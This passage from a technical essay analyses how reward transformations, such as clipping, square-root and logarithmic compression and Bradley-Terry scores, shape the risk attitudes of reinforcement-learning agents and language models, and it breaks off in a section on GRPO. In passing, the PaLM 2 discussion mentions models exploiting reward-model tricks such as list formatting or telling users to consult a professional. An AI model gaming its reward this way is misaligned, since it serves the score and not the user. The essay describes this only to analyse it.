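The slope of h is low where changes in wealth are large, so the changes in h are about equally large at every level of wealth. In the coin game with everything staked, a player with wealth u gains 0.5u or loses 0.4u, and the average squared change is 0.205u². The slope of h is then proportional to 1/u, which makes h a logarithm. PPO trained on changes in the learned h had a median of 17,517 coins and a mean of 956,884.

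If the agent instead wins or loses the same number of coins at every level of wealth, v is constant, h is a straight line, and the method trains a risk-neutral agent. If the prizes are added to its total, this agent would take the 40-or-100 gamble at any wealth, even at 20, where an agent with logarithmic utility takes the sure 40. The method therefore derives the agent's attitude to risk from how wealth changes, without using the designer's preferences.

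Baumann and colleagues tried the method with another algorithm on two standard control tasks, changing the length of a pole or a robot arm's link between training and testing. Over five runs each, the method helped slightly with the pole and a good deal with the robot arm. But the pole task gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so the formula for h produces a straight line, and a changed attitude to risk seems unlikely to explain the small gain.

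In a later review, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) find the same problem in tasks where an agent can break down for good, where other agents are learning at the same time, or where the state keeps drifting. Adding wealth to the state makes the coin game's reward Markov, but wealth never settles into a stable distribution. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises the long-run reward per step, still recommends staking everything, because it takes the expectation before letting the number of rounds grow.

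One of the review's examples seems to be about the planning horizon rather than repeated bets of one's wealth. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always goes direct will eventually be destroyed. Since a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips, the safe route has the higher ordinary expected return if the robot has more than about 22 trips to make. A risk-neutral agent can therefore avoid the mistake by planning over a longer horizon instead of one trip at a time.

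The review also describes two newer remedies. One adds a growth-rate estimate, calculated from a sliding window of recent results, to the usual objective. The other leaves the reward unchanged and trains the agent on many successive rounds per episode. Agents trained with either method chose better stakes in the coin game. The longer episodes seem to work largely because huge wins become too rare to appear in training, much as an inexperienced agent undervalues the St Petersburg ticket. Baumann and colleagues caution that researchers have tried all these methods only in fairly simple environments, and they do not settle how discounting fits in.

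### Do the dynamics determine the utility?

Ole Peters, a physicist who worked on the PPO experiment, is the leading advocate of ergodicity economics, which evaluates gambles by how wealth grows over time. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026), Peters and Adamou argue that an agent should choose the process that will almost certainly leave it richer if it waits long enough. This means maximising expected wealth when gains and losses are added to wealth, and the expected logarithm of wealth when they multiply it. Other dynamics require other utility functions. The utility function then follows from the agent's circumstances, without a psychological theory of what money is worth. That would suit reinforcement learning because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, a machine has no psychology.

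Peters and Adamou also claim that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", and that such agents are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the dynamics. The coin game is a counterexample. A player with utility −1/w stakes about an eighth of their wealth, and that wealth almost certainly grows in the long run, though more slowly than with the Kelly stake.

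In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson conceded that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he will, given enough rounds. But he denied that this settles what a person should want, and he still preferred to follow his own tastes for risk. In the coin game, Kelly's player has a 69 per cent chance of being ahead of the square-root player after 100 rounds and a 96 per cent chance after 1,000. But the square-root player's expected wealth after 1,000 rounds is about 200,000 times as high. Someone who cares enough about the remaining 4 per cent of cases can prefer to stake half without misjudging the odds.

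Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, makes the same comparison for an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. Utility functions with constant relative risk aversion ρ, such as √w with ρ = ½ and −1/w with ρ = 2, recommend putting this share in the risky asset:

(expected return − safe return) / (ρ × variance)

Maximising growth gives the same formula with ρ = 1, the value for logarithmic utility. If the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, the growth maximiser borrows money to invest 125 per cent of their wealth in it, while an investor with ρ = 5 invests 25 per cent.

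Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes too few falsifiable predictions. For example, he doubts that it can determine how much someone should consume and invest over three periods of life. The challenge is fair, but the label "pseudoscience" seems too strong. Toda accepts that the growth rule makes a testable prediction about portfolios, and Peters and Adamou predict that people will act as if their utility had changed when the dynamics change.

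A Copenhagen experiment tested that prediction. Participants made 312 choices in which a coin toss added or subtracted money, and another 312 in which it multiplied their money. They were more cautious when it multiplied. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, object that participants were paid only once, at the end, based on ten randomly chosen rounds and with limits on the amount. An economist would have to model how each choice affected that payment, but the experimenters analysed every round as if it were the only one. Multiplied gains are also harder to work out, which may have made people more cautious. Peters and Adamou maintain that recent experiments give robust evidence that behaviour changes in this way. Even if people adapt to the dynamics, that does not show that they should, or that a designer should want a machine to do so.

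Doctor and colleagues also deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. A person can weigh the possible outcomes of a single choice without receiving their average. To show that the growth rate can be a bad guide, they imagine someone with 10,000 dollars who faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves the person with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round with a probability of 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the person has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with 10 million dollars. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because its average logarithm to base 10 is −3 per round and B's is about −19.

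Peters and Adamou could reply that their rule is meant for long runs, and that over enough rounds B would end worse. But real runs end, and the dynamics don't determine how long a run has to be before the rule applies. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, since an agent with that utility would also choose A. William Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, admits a milder form of the problem in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). He credits the Kelly rule with the highest median wealth, but counts among its faults the extremely large bets it recommends when the odds are very good. On an even-money bet with a 99 per cent chance of winning, a player following the rule stakes 98 per cent of their wealth.

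The choice also depends on whose wealth matters. Suppose a company runs ten agents on independent coins and divides their total wealth equally among them after every round. If they all stake everything, the total typically grows by about 4 per cent a round, although a lone agent doing the same would lose 5 per cent. Peters and Adamou accept expected values when enough players actually pool their results. The rules of the coin toss do not determine whether the reward should represent the wealth of one agent or of the whole group, so the designer has to decide.

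### Repeating a bet one would refuse

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that repetition does not justify accepting a long series of bets that one would refuse singly, even if it makes a good average result nearly certain. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a coin toss to win 200 dollars or lose 100. One of them declined, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets.

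A series of a hundred bets has an expected gain of 5,000 dollars and a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money. Samuelson nevertheless proved that the colleague was inconsistent to accept the series if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth it could bring him to. Suppose 99 bets are over and one remains. The colleague would rather skip it, whatever he has won or lost so far, so he prefers 99 bets to a hundred. The 99th bet is then the last one, and the same reasoning rules it out, and so on back to the first. The small chance of an overall loss is not enough to justify the series, because the largest possible loss has grown to 10,000 dollars.

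The proof requires that the person refuse the single bet at every level of wealth in that range, and Samuelson warned against applying it more widely. A person with logarithmic utility refuses the single bet only if they own less than 200 dollars, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who is richer or might become so. An agent with CARA utility does meet the condition if its coefficient is above about 0.0048 per dollar, because it then refuses the bet at every level of wealth. It must therefore refuse any number of these bets. For the same reason, the CARA agent in the previous section took the sure 40 a hundred times in a row.

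Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets at a hundredth of the size, winning 2 dollars or losing 1 each time. Dividing a risk into smaller independent parts reduces it, whereas adding more risks of the same size raises the most one can lose. Smaller bets also help in the coin game. Playing more rounds makes ruin more likely for someone who stakes everything, but a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time is likely to get richer.

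Samuelson also considered a rule of always choosing the option that will more probably leave one better off. This resembles Peters and Adamou's criterion, but applies to a single choice or a short series. Samuelson objected that someone following the rule would accept a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 per cent chance of losing a million, and could prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Ranking options by long-run growth rate avoids such cycles because each option's rate is a single number, but it requires considering an endless run.

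### Agents that stop when their resources run out

A player who loses 40 per cent of their wealth at a time never reaches zero, but many agents have to stop when their money, energy or a user's patience runs out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study such agents when they maximise an ordinary expected sum of rewards. Each reward also changes the agent's budget. The run ends when the budget reaches zero, and the agent does not bear any loss beyond what it had left.

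In their example, an AI assistant earns points for a user's satisfaction and can respond in three ways:

| Response | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the moderate answer when it has plenty of points. When it has 10 points and one round left, it gives the very detailed answer, because a 100-point loss would take away only the 10 it still has.

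If many rounds remain, an assistant that runs out of points also loses everything it could have earned later. Each later round is worth about 7 points, so with 200 rounds to go, even a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation lowers its expected total by about 70 points. So when it has few points, the assistant prefers to ask harmless questions until it has more than 20, enough to survive one bad moderate answer.

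Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the assistant risk-seeking in the short conversation and risk-averse in the long one, but they note that these words describe the actions it chooses, not the shape of a utility function. In both conversations, the assistant is risk-neutral in the sum of the rewards it receives. A designer who saw only its choices might wrongly conclude that its attitude to risk had changed.

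The reckless answer is a problem if the user or the company bears the full loss of 100. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not help, since an assistant with 10 points can still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a harmless alternative instead. Here, a request for more detail would have to be worth more than 9 points when the budget is low. If the designer can drop the researchers' assumption of limited liability, it is simpler to deduct the full loss in the final round. The very detailed answer is then worth 4.5 points again, so the assistant gives the moderate one.

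## Atari agents that clip or compress the score

A video game's score is a raw quantity, so an agent that maximises its expected score is risk-neutral in points. But some games award single points and others award thousands, which makes it hard for one neural network to learn both kinds. Engineers usually fix this by shrinking the large rewards, and some of these fixes also change which gambles the agent accepts, even though they are not meant to address risk.

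### Clipping each reward

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 console games from the pixels on the screen. A neural network estimated the return that would follow each action. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) report one change to the games' rewards during training, which set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1.

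Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to limit the size of the network's errors, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for many games. The network corrects its estimates in proportion to their errors, so without clipping, a game that awards thousands of points at a time would change the network far more than a game that awards single points. Mnih and colleagues also warned that clipping could hurt the agent's play, because the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

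*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points. A dot is worth 10 and a cherry 100, according to *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). After clipping, each counts as 1, so the agent values two dots more than one ghost.

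In the 40-or-100 gamble, the agent takes the sure 40, because it counts as 1 and the gamble averages 0.5. It would also take a single sure point over a 99 per cent chance of 1,600. The agent is not averse to spread in points, even though these choices look extremely cautious. It is indifferent between a sure 100 and an even chance of 10 or 190, because each of those scores counts as 1.

Clipping makes the agent risk-seeking about losses. It prefers an even chance of losing 100 points to a sure loss of 40, because the gamble averages −0.5 after clipping and the sure loss counts as −1. It would even accept a 51 per cent chance of winning 1 point against a 49 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

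Clipping probably changed how agents played Bowling. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, consider a version with a single throw, in which a clipped reward makes knocking down one pin as good as knocking down all ten. In their results for the full game, Rainbow, an agent that clips its rewards, scored 30, while random play scored 35 and an average human 161. Their own agent, trained on the real score, scored 216. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because their agent also learned from an expert's demonstrations and used a higher discount factor.

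Clipping seems to have done more good than harm in most Atari games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents on 57 games at once and measured their scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100 per cent. The baseline agent's median score was almost 60 per cent with clipping and close to 0 without it. This benefit may not carry over to other tasks, because *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes it to the design of many Atari games, which happens to favour collecting many rewards, whatever their size.

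### Compressing the estimated return

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the network's estimates of the return, using the function

h(x) = sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

where sign(x) is 1 for gains and −1 for losses. For moderate scores h behaves much like the square root that Cramer applied to the St Petersburg prize. The term εx, with ε = 0.01, keeps the inverse function from becoming too steep.

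Let Q(s, a) be the compressed estimate for action a in state s. The transformed Bellman update is

Q(s, a) ← E[ h( r + γ · max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)) ) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The algorithm converts the best estimate for the next state back into points, discounts it and adds the reward r. It then compresses the result and averages over whatever chance might bring. Because it adds up rewards in points first, it bends their total and not each payment.

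If nothing is random, there is nothing to average and the compression is harmless. Let Q\* be the true best return in points, and suppose that the estimates for the next state are already h(Q\*). Converting them back gives Q\*, so the update yields

h( r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ) = h( Q\*(s, a) )

The compressed values are therefore consistent with each other. Because h is always increasing, they also rank the actions in the same order as the points do. With ε = 0, an action that leads to 40 points has a compressed value of 5.40, and one that leads to 35 points has a compressed value of 5.00.

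With chance, the algorithm averages values that it has already compressed. For an even chance of 100 or nothing, again with ε = 0, the estimate settles at

½ · (√101 − 1) + ½ · 0 ≈ 4.52

The gamble's expected transformed score is 4.52, below the 5.40 for a sure 40 points, so the agent takes the sure 40. Converting 4.52 back into points gives a certainty equivalent of about 29.5. With ε = 0.01, the certainty equivalent is 31.6.

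The agent's caution depends on how many points the game awards. With ε = 0.01, it prefers a sure 40 per cent of a prize to an even chance of the whole prize only when the prize is between about 5 and 16,500 points. Below that range h is nearly linear, and above it the term εx dominates. For example, the agent prefers an even chance of 100,000 points to 40,000 points for sure.

The agent's choice also depends on how many points it still expects to earn. The update compresses the sum of the next reward and all later ones, so future points act as wealth, but points already scored don't enter the formula. Suppose ε = 0 and the agent faces the 40-or-100 choice. If its later points are certain, it takes the sure 40 when they total fewer than 21.5 and gambles when they total more. On the last move of a game, it takes the sure 40 even if it has already scored 10,000 points.

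An agent that maximised the expected value of h(final score) would make the opposite choice on that last move. The update is in effect Howard and Matheson's recursion with h in place of the exponential, but the exponential is the only curved utility for which past rewards can safely be ignored.

If the agent expects a negative total, the curve bends the other way. With ε = 0, the agent treats an even chance of losing 100 or nothing as equivalent to a sure loss of 29.5. It therefore prefers this gamble to a sure loss of 40, although the gamble's expected loss is 50. The agent is risk-averse when it expects to gain points overall and risk-seeking when it expects to lose them.

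### Who noticed the effect of chance

Pohlen and colleagues claim that the best policy stays the same only for tasks without randomness. In an appendix, they add that in tasks with randomness, the estimates may converge to something other than h(Q\*). They prove that the estimates converge, but only for discount factors below a limit of about 0.02 for their h, and their agent used 0.999. They leave the question to future work and don't connect the compressed averages with an attitude to risk.

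Most researchers also ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, so any points it could have scored afterwards counted as zero. Pohlen and colleagues remark that this makes the agent risk-averse, but whether it does depends on the game. If 1,000 points remain on a level and the agent can go on collecting them with its next life, losing a life loses the agent 1,000 points in training and almost none in the real game. If each life brings a separate 400 points, losing one at its start loses it 400 points in both cases.

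Later agents adopted the compression. R2D2, which Kapturowski and colleagues presented in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), rescaled values instead of clipping rewards and was the first agent to exceed human level in 52 of the 57 Atari games. DeepMind's MuZero used the same function. *Agent57* (2020) described such a function as a way to make values easier for a network to approximate. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) called this kind of compression the dominant method for Atari agents that don't clip rewards.

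Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli had already introduced a correction for chance in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They stored estimates as logarithms to help agents learn well with lower discount factors, and noticed that averaging logarithms underestimates the value of anything uncertain. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which also makes Bernoulli's player cautious, but they treated it as an error to remove.

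The remedy uses two step sizes. The algorithm first moves the current estimate a small fraction β of the way towards the latest result, measured in points. It then takes the logarithm and averages. The logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short distance, so the average is close to an average in points.

For Atari, van Seijen and colleagues stored ln(x + 0.017), shifted and rescaled. Without the correction, an even chance of 100 points or nothing would be worth about 1.3 points to the agent. With their β of 0.1, it is worth about 47.4, so the agent is much more willing to gamble. They proved that the estimates converge to the ordinary expected returns if β shrinks to zero during training. The method estimates gains and losses separately, each with its own logarithm, so the correction also removes risk-seeking over losses.

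In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) show that many non-linear updates still converge, and suggest that these might describe the preferences of people and animals better than the standard equation does. Convergence makes an algorithm usable, but a designer who wanted the most points would still get a policy for a different goal.

### Rescaling and averaging in points

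PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in 2016, makes large scores manageable without a nonlinear transformation. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns the network is learning to predict. The network predicts (return − μ)/σ, and multiplying by σ and adding μ converts the prediction back to points.

Suppose μ is 30 and σ is 20. A sure 40 becomes 0.5, while the gamble becomes 3.5 or −1.5, which average 1. Converting that average back gives 30 + 20 × 1 = 50, more than the sure 40, so the agent gambles. Shifting and stretching the rewards doesn't change how gambles are ranked, and the same is true of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

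The statistics change as the agent improves, which would alter every prediction at once, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to cancel the change. If μ rises to 50 and σ to 40, the prediction of 0.5 for the sure 40 becomes −0.25, which still represents 40 points.

In the experiment on 57 games, an agent with PopArt had a median score of 110 per cent with clipped rewards and 101 per cent without clipping, so it no longer needed clipping to learn. But when Pohlen and colleagues replaced the compression in their own agent with PopArt, the overall results were much worse. They suspect that large rewards arrived before PopArt's running statistics had adjusted.

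DreamerV3, a more recent agent from Danijar Hafner's group, handles rewards of very different sizes with a logarithm that also works for negative numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

The agent learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined runs. A critic network estimates returns, and an actor network chooses actions. The critic assigns a probability to each return in a fixed list. The first version and the published one average over that list differently.

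The first version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used 255 values evenly spaced on the symlog scale. The critic averaged them on that scale and then converted the average back into points. For an even chance of 100 points or nothing, the average is ½ · ln 101 ≈ 2.31, which converts to about 9 points instead of the expected 50. The actor averaged its imagined returns in points, so this undervaluation could affect the policy only through the critic's estimates.

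The published version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), converts the values on the list into points before the critic averages them. The gaps between values still grow roughly in proportion to the size of the values. If the list has 255 values, a return of 100 falls between 95 and 112, and the training target gives them probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, so the average is again 100. For the gamble, half the probability is on 0 and the other half is on 95 and 112, so the estimate is 50.

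Training remains stable because the size of each correction depends only on the probabilities, not on the number of points, so a million-point prize doesn't cause larger corrections than a ten-point one. Hafner and colleagues introduce this method for noisy targets such as rewards and returns. It also corrects the agent's attitude to risk, although they don't present it as doing so.

DreamerV3 also only rescales the actor's returns, dividing them by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles unless that distance is below 1. It is therefore risk-neutral in discounted points, apart from the effects of a small bonus for random actions and errors in its networks.

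DreamerV3 is still in use. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) ran its official code as a baseline, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a successor, DreamerV4. DQN's clipping and R2D2's compressed averages come from earlier generations of agents, but a new agent that reuses the code of either will have the same attitude to risk as the original.

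### How much chance there is in an Atari game

The compression may hardly matter for Atari. An emulator that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs produces the same game, and without chance the compressed values rank actions correctly. This is a good defence of the original experiments. When Pohlen and colleagues removed the compression in six games, their agent also played much worse, so any distortion the compression caused there was smaller than its benefit to learning.

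The defence is weaker for later experiments, where researchers added randomness. In the version of Atari that van Seijen and colleagues used, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. The effects of parts of the game that the agent can't see also look random to the agent.

Ordinary fluctuations still make little difference. If the agent has equal chances of scoring 950 or 1,050 further points, compression with ε = 0.01 lowers the value of this prospect by only about 0.4 points from its mean of 1,000.

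The effect is much larger when all future points are at stake. If a jump leads to 1,000 further points three quarters of the time and ends the game otherwise, its mean is 750 points. Averaging the compressed returns makes it equivalent to a certain 632 or so, so the agent would rather take a safe route worth 650. In a game, this might lose the agent some points or just make it look careful.

Clipping can distort an agent's choices even when outcomes are certain, as the ghosts and dots in Ms. Pac-Man show. Averaging compressed scores would matter most in tasks with large, unavoidable risks, such as trading, card games or running machines that can break down. Compression makes the agent cautious about gains, which a designer might welcome, but the same code makes it risk-seeking in a task with only losses. With ε = 0.01, it would accept a certain loss of at most 31.6 to avoid an even chance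 of losing 100, although the average loss from that gamble is 50. The designer could not discover this from the reward function, which still counts every unit of loss equally, because the compression is in the learning algorithm.

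## Rewards for training language models

Atari games come with a score, but developers who train a language model must supply the reward themselves. For open-ended answers they often use a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics and programming they can use a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Neither kind of reward comes from anyone's choices between gambles, so the relative sizes of the gaps between a reward model's scores may not reflect anyone's attitude to risk. A checker avoids this problem because it gives only two possible rewards, which leaves just one gap.

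### Scores from people's comparisons

To collect the data, developers show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual reward model from the Bradley-Terry model of such choices. Each answer has a score r, and

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 5 gives 99.3 per cent. Developers train the network so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes no prediction, so only the differences within a prompt have a meaning.

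The size of the gap between two answers' fitted scores therefore reflects how often raters disagree. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that quality scores contain random noise. If the average gap is μ and the noise has scale s, raters prefer the better answer with probability σ(μ/s). If raters were twice as noisy, every gap in the fitted scores would halve, even though the answers were as good as before.

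In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example of how the frequency with which an answer wins can mislead. People would nearly always prefer an answer with an obvious spelling mistake corrected to the original, and they would nearly always prefer an answer with dangerous medical advice removed. The Bradley-Terry model therefore treats the two corrections as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the network has to use other pairs to guess how often people would disagree.

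Raters could reveal von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities if developers asked them about gambles, but developers normally ask them only to compare definite answers. Training nevertheless maximises the expected score, as if the scores were such utilities.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a request for a poem. Two developers may agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must give at least one of them the wrong model.

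Taking expectations can be justified here. A language model assigns each prompt a lottery over answers, so a preference between two models is a preference between gambles. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a developer's preferences between models satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, there is a score whose expected value ranks the models as the developer does. To estimate that score, they asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 judgements.

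In a small test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the sums of money favoured the model they preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model but relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, did so in 83 per cent. The sums clearly contain information that the comparisons lack. But the sums rank gambles correctly only if the developer is risk-neutral in money, which Whitfill and Slocum in effect assume by making utility linear in money. They mention asking about lotteries only as future work.

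### A sure 2 or an even chance of 0 or 5

Suppose a cautious way of answering a vague question always scores 2. A bolder way scores 5 if the model correctly guesses what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The bolder way has the higher expected score, 2.5, so ordinary training favours it.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose replacing the score with

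u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, u is the logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers the answer to the reference. If the reference scores 0, the cautious approach has a transformed score of −0.127. The bold approach has −0.007 or −0.693, an average of −0.350, so the cautious one is now better. The gamble's certainty equivalent is a score of only about 0.87.

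This depends on the reference score, because the curve bends sharply near it and is almost straight well below it. If the reference score is above about 4.15, both approaches usually score below it and the bold one is better again. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the original model's answers. Most of those answers are on the straighter part of the curve, so the transformation discourages gambling mainly where scores are already excellent.

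The case for the logarithm comes from another part of the training objective. Developers usually penalise the new model for moving away from a reference model, the version that existed before this stage of training. The new model then maximises

E[u] − γ · KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its answer probabilities have moved, and γ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(u/γ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

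With this penalty, the unit of reward affects which policy is best. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and they score 0 and 2. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the higher-scoring answer, and doubling the scores changes nothing. With γ = 1, the best policy gives that answer 88 per cent of the time, and doubling the scores raises this to 98 per cent. To keep the same policy when the scores are multiplied by some factor, γ must be multiplied by the same factor. Noisier raters produce smaller gaps between scores, which also keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

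Wang and colleagues want the trained model's probability of giving an answer to be proportional to the reference model's probability of giving it, multiplied by the probability that the answer is good. An answer is good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer. With γ = 1, exp(u) must then equal the probability that the answer is good, which gives the formula above. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. Training on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, although the reward model probably can't tell the two apart reliably. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01.

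The logarithm also makes it easier to combine two goals. One answer might beat the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 per cent of the time on one goal and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities, so if the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer, the balanced answer is 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both goals.

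Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. Two separate evaluator models preferred the versions trained on transformed scores at every distance from the reference model. These versions received fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. They also relied less on tricks that the reward model overvalues, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score without taking the logarithm made no difference, and taking the logarithm with the same reference score for every prompt made results worse.

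These results support the transformation as a defence against errors in high scores. They do not show that it matches anyone's attitude to risk, since Wang and colleagues did not ask people to choose between gambles either. A designer who wants caution can also impose it directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that maximises the average score, after the penalty, of the worst fraction of a model's answers to each prompt. This average is the score's CVaR. With a fraction of one half, it is 0 for the bold approach and 2 for the cautious one, before any penalty.

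### Rewards of 1 and 0

A checker for a mathematics problem produces only two outcomes. Let f be any function that gives success a higher value than failure. For a reward r of 0 or 1,

f(r) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] · r

When the reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, applying a utility function f that ranks success above failure only shifts and stretches the reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the pass rate, the expected utility is f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] · p. This is highest when p is highest, so a square root, a logarithm of 1 + r and an exponential utility all lead to the same choice. It makes no difference whether the reward is a utility or a count of correct answers, because anyone who prefers success to failure and maximises expected utility wants the highest pass rate.

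With three possible outcomes, the spacing between their rewards matters again. Programming tasks often come with many tests, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) used the share passed as the reward in one set of experiments. Suppose a model can patch a program so that it passes 40 tests out of 100, or rewrite it with an even chance of passing all or none. The rewrite has the higher expected reward, 50% against 40%. A user who finds the patched program useful might still prefer the patch, but it would be useless to one who needs every test to pass.

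Exams that allow a candidate to leave a question blank raise the same issue. Let a correct answer earn 1, no answer earn 0 and a wrong answer cost c. Answering is better than abstaining when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

Without a penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of c = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with c = 3, when it is more than 75 per cent likely. A designer who can state the break-even probability can therefore calculate the penalty, and the three rewards are then von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

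*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) uses unequal penalties to train a model that judges whether candidate answers are correct. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict, −0.3 for rejecting a right answer and −0.8 for accepting a wrong one. To maximise expected reward, the model should accept an answer only if it is at least 58 per cent likely to be right. If the two penalties were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

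A reward for correctness alone also gives a model no reason to report its uncertainty. *SanSi* (2026) considers a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. If the reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, the model does best by putting all the probability on one option. Subtracting the probability it gave to the chosen option penalizes confidence, and training then improves the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities, on average. In three runs, the calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, which had similar accuracy.

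Finally, a user may care about the total over many tasks. Suppose a coding agent has 100 tasks, each with a reward of 1 or 0. A familiar method is certain to solve 40 of them, while a new method has an even chance of solving all of them or none. Although each reward has only two possible values, the total can be 0, 40 or 100. An agent that maximises the expected total will choose the new method, which has an expected total of 50, but a user who needs some working results by the evening may prefer the familiar one.

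In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) group questions into bundles, add up the rewards in each, and train models to be risk-averse about the totals. They give extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and no weight to the highest-scoring ones. They report better results on mathematics, programming and questions with images than with GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training.

But their objective probably doesn't represent a different preference. They draw the questions in a bundle independently and the model answers each one separately, so the number of correct answers has a binomial distribution that depends only on the size of the bundle and the average pass rate. A model with a higher average pass rate is better under any attitude to risk in the total, so the gains presumably come from how training proceeds. Caution about a total can change which model is best only when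 successes are linked, as they are when one method works on all 100 tasks or none.

### What GRPO changes

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with each other. The weight of each answer in the update is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

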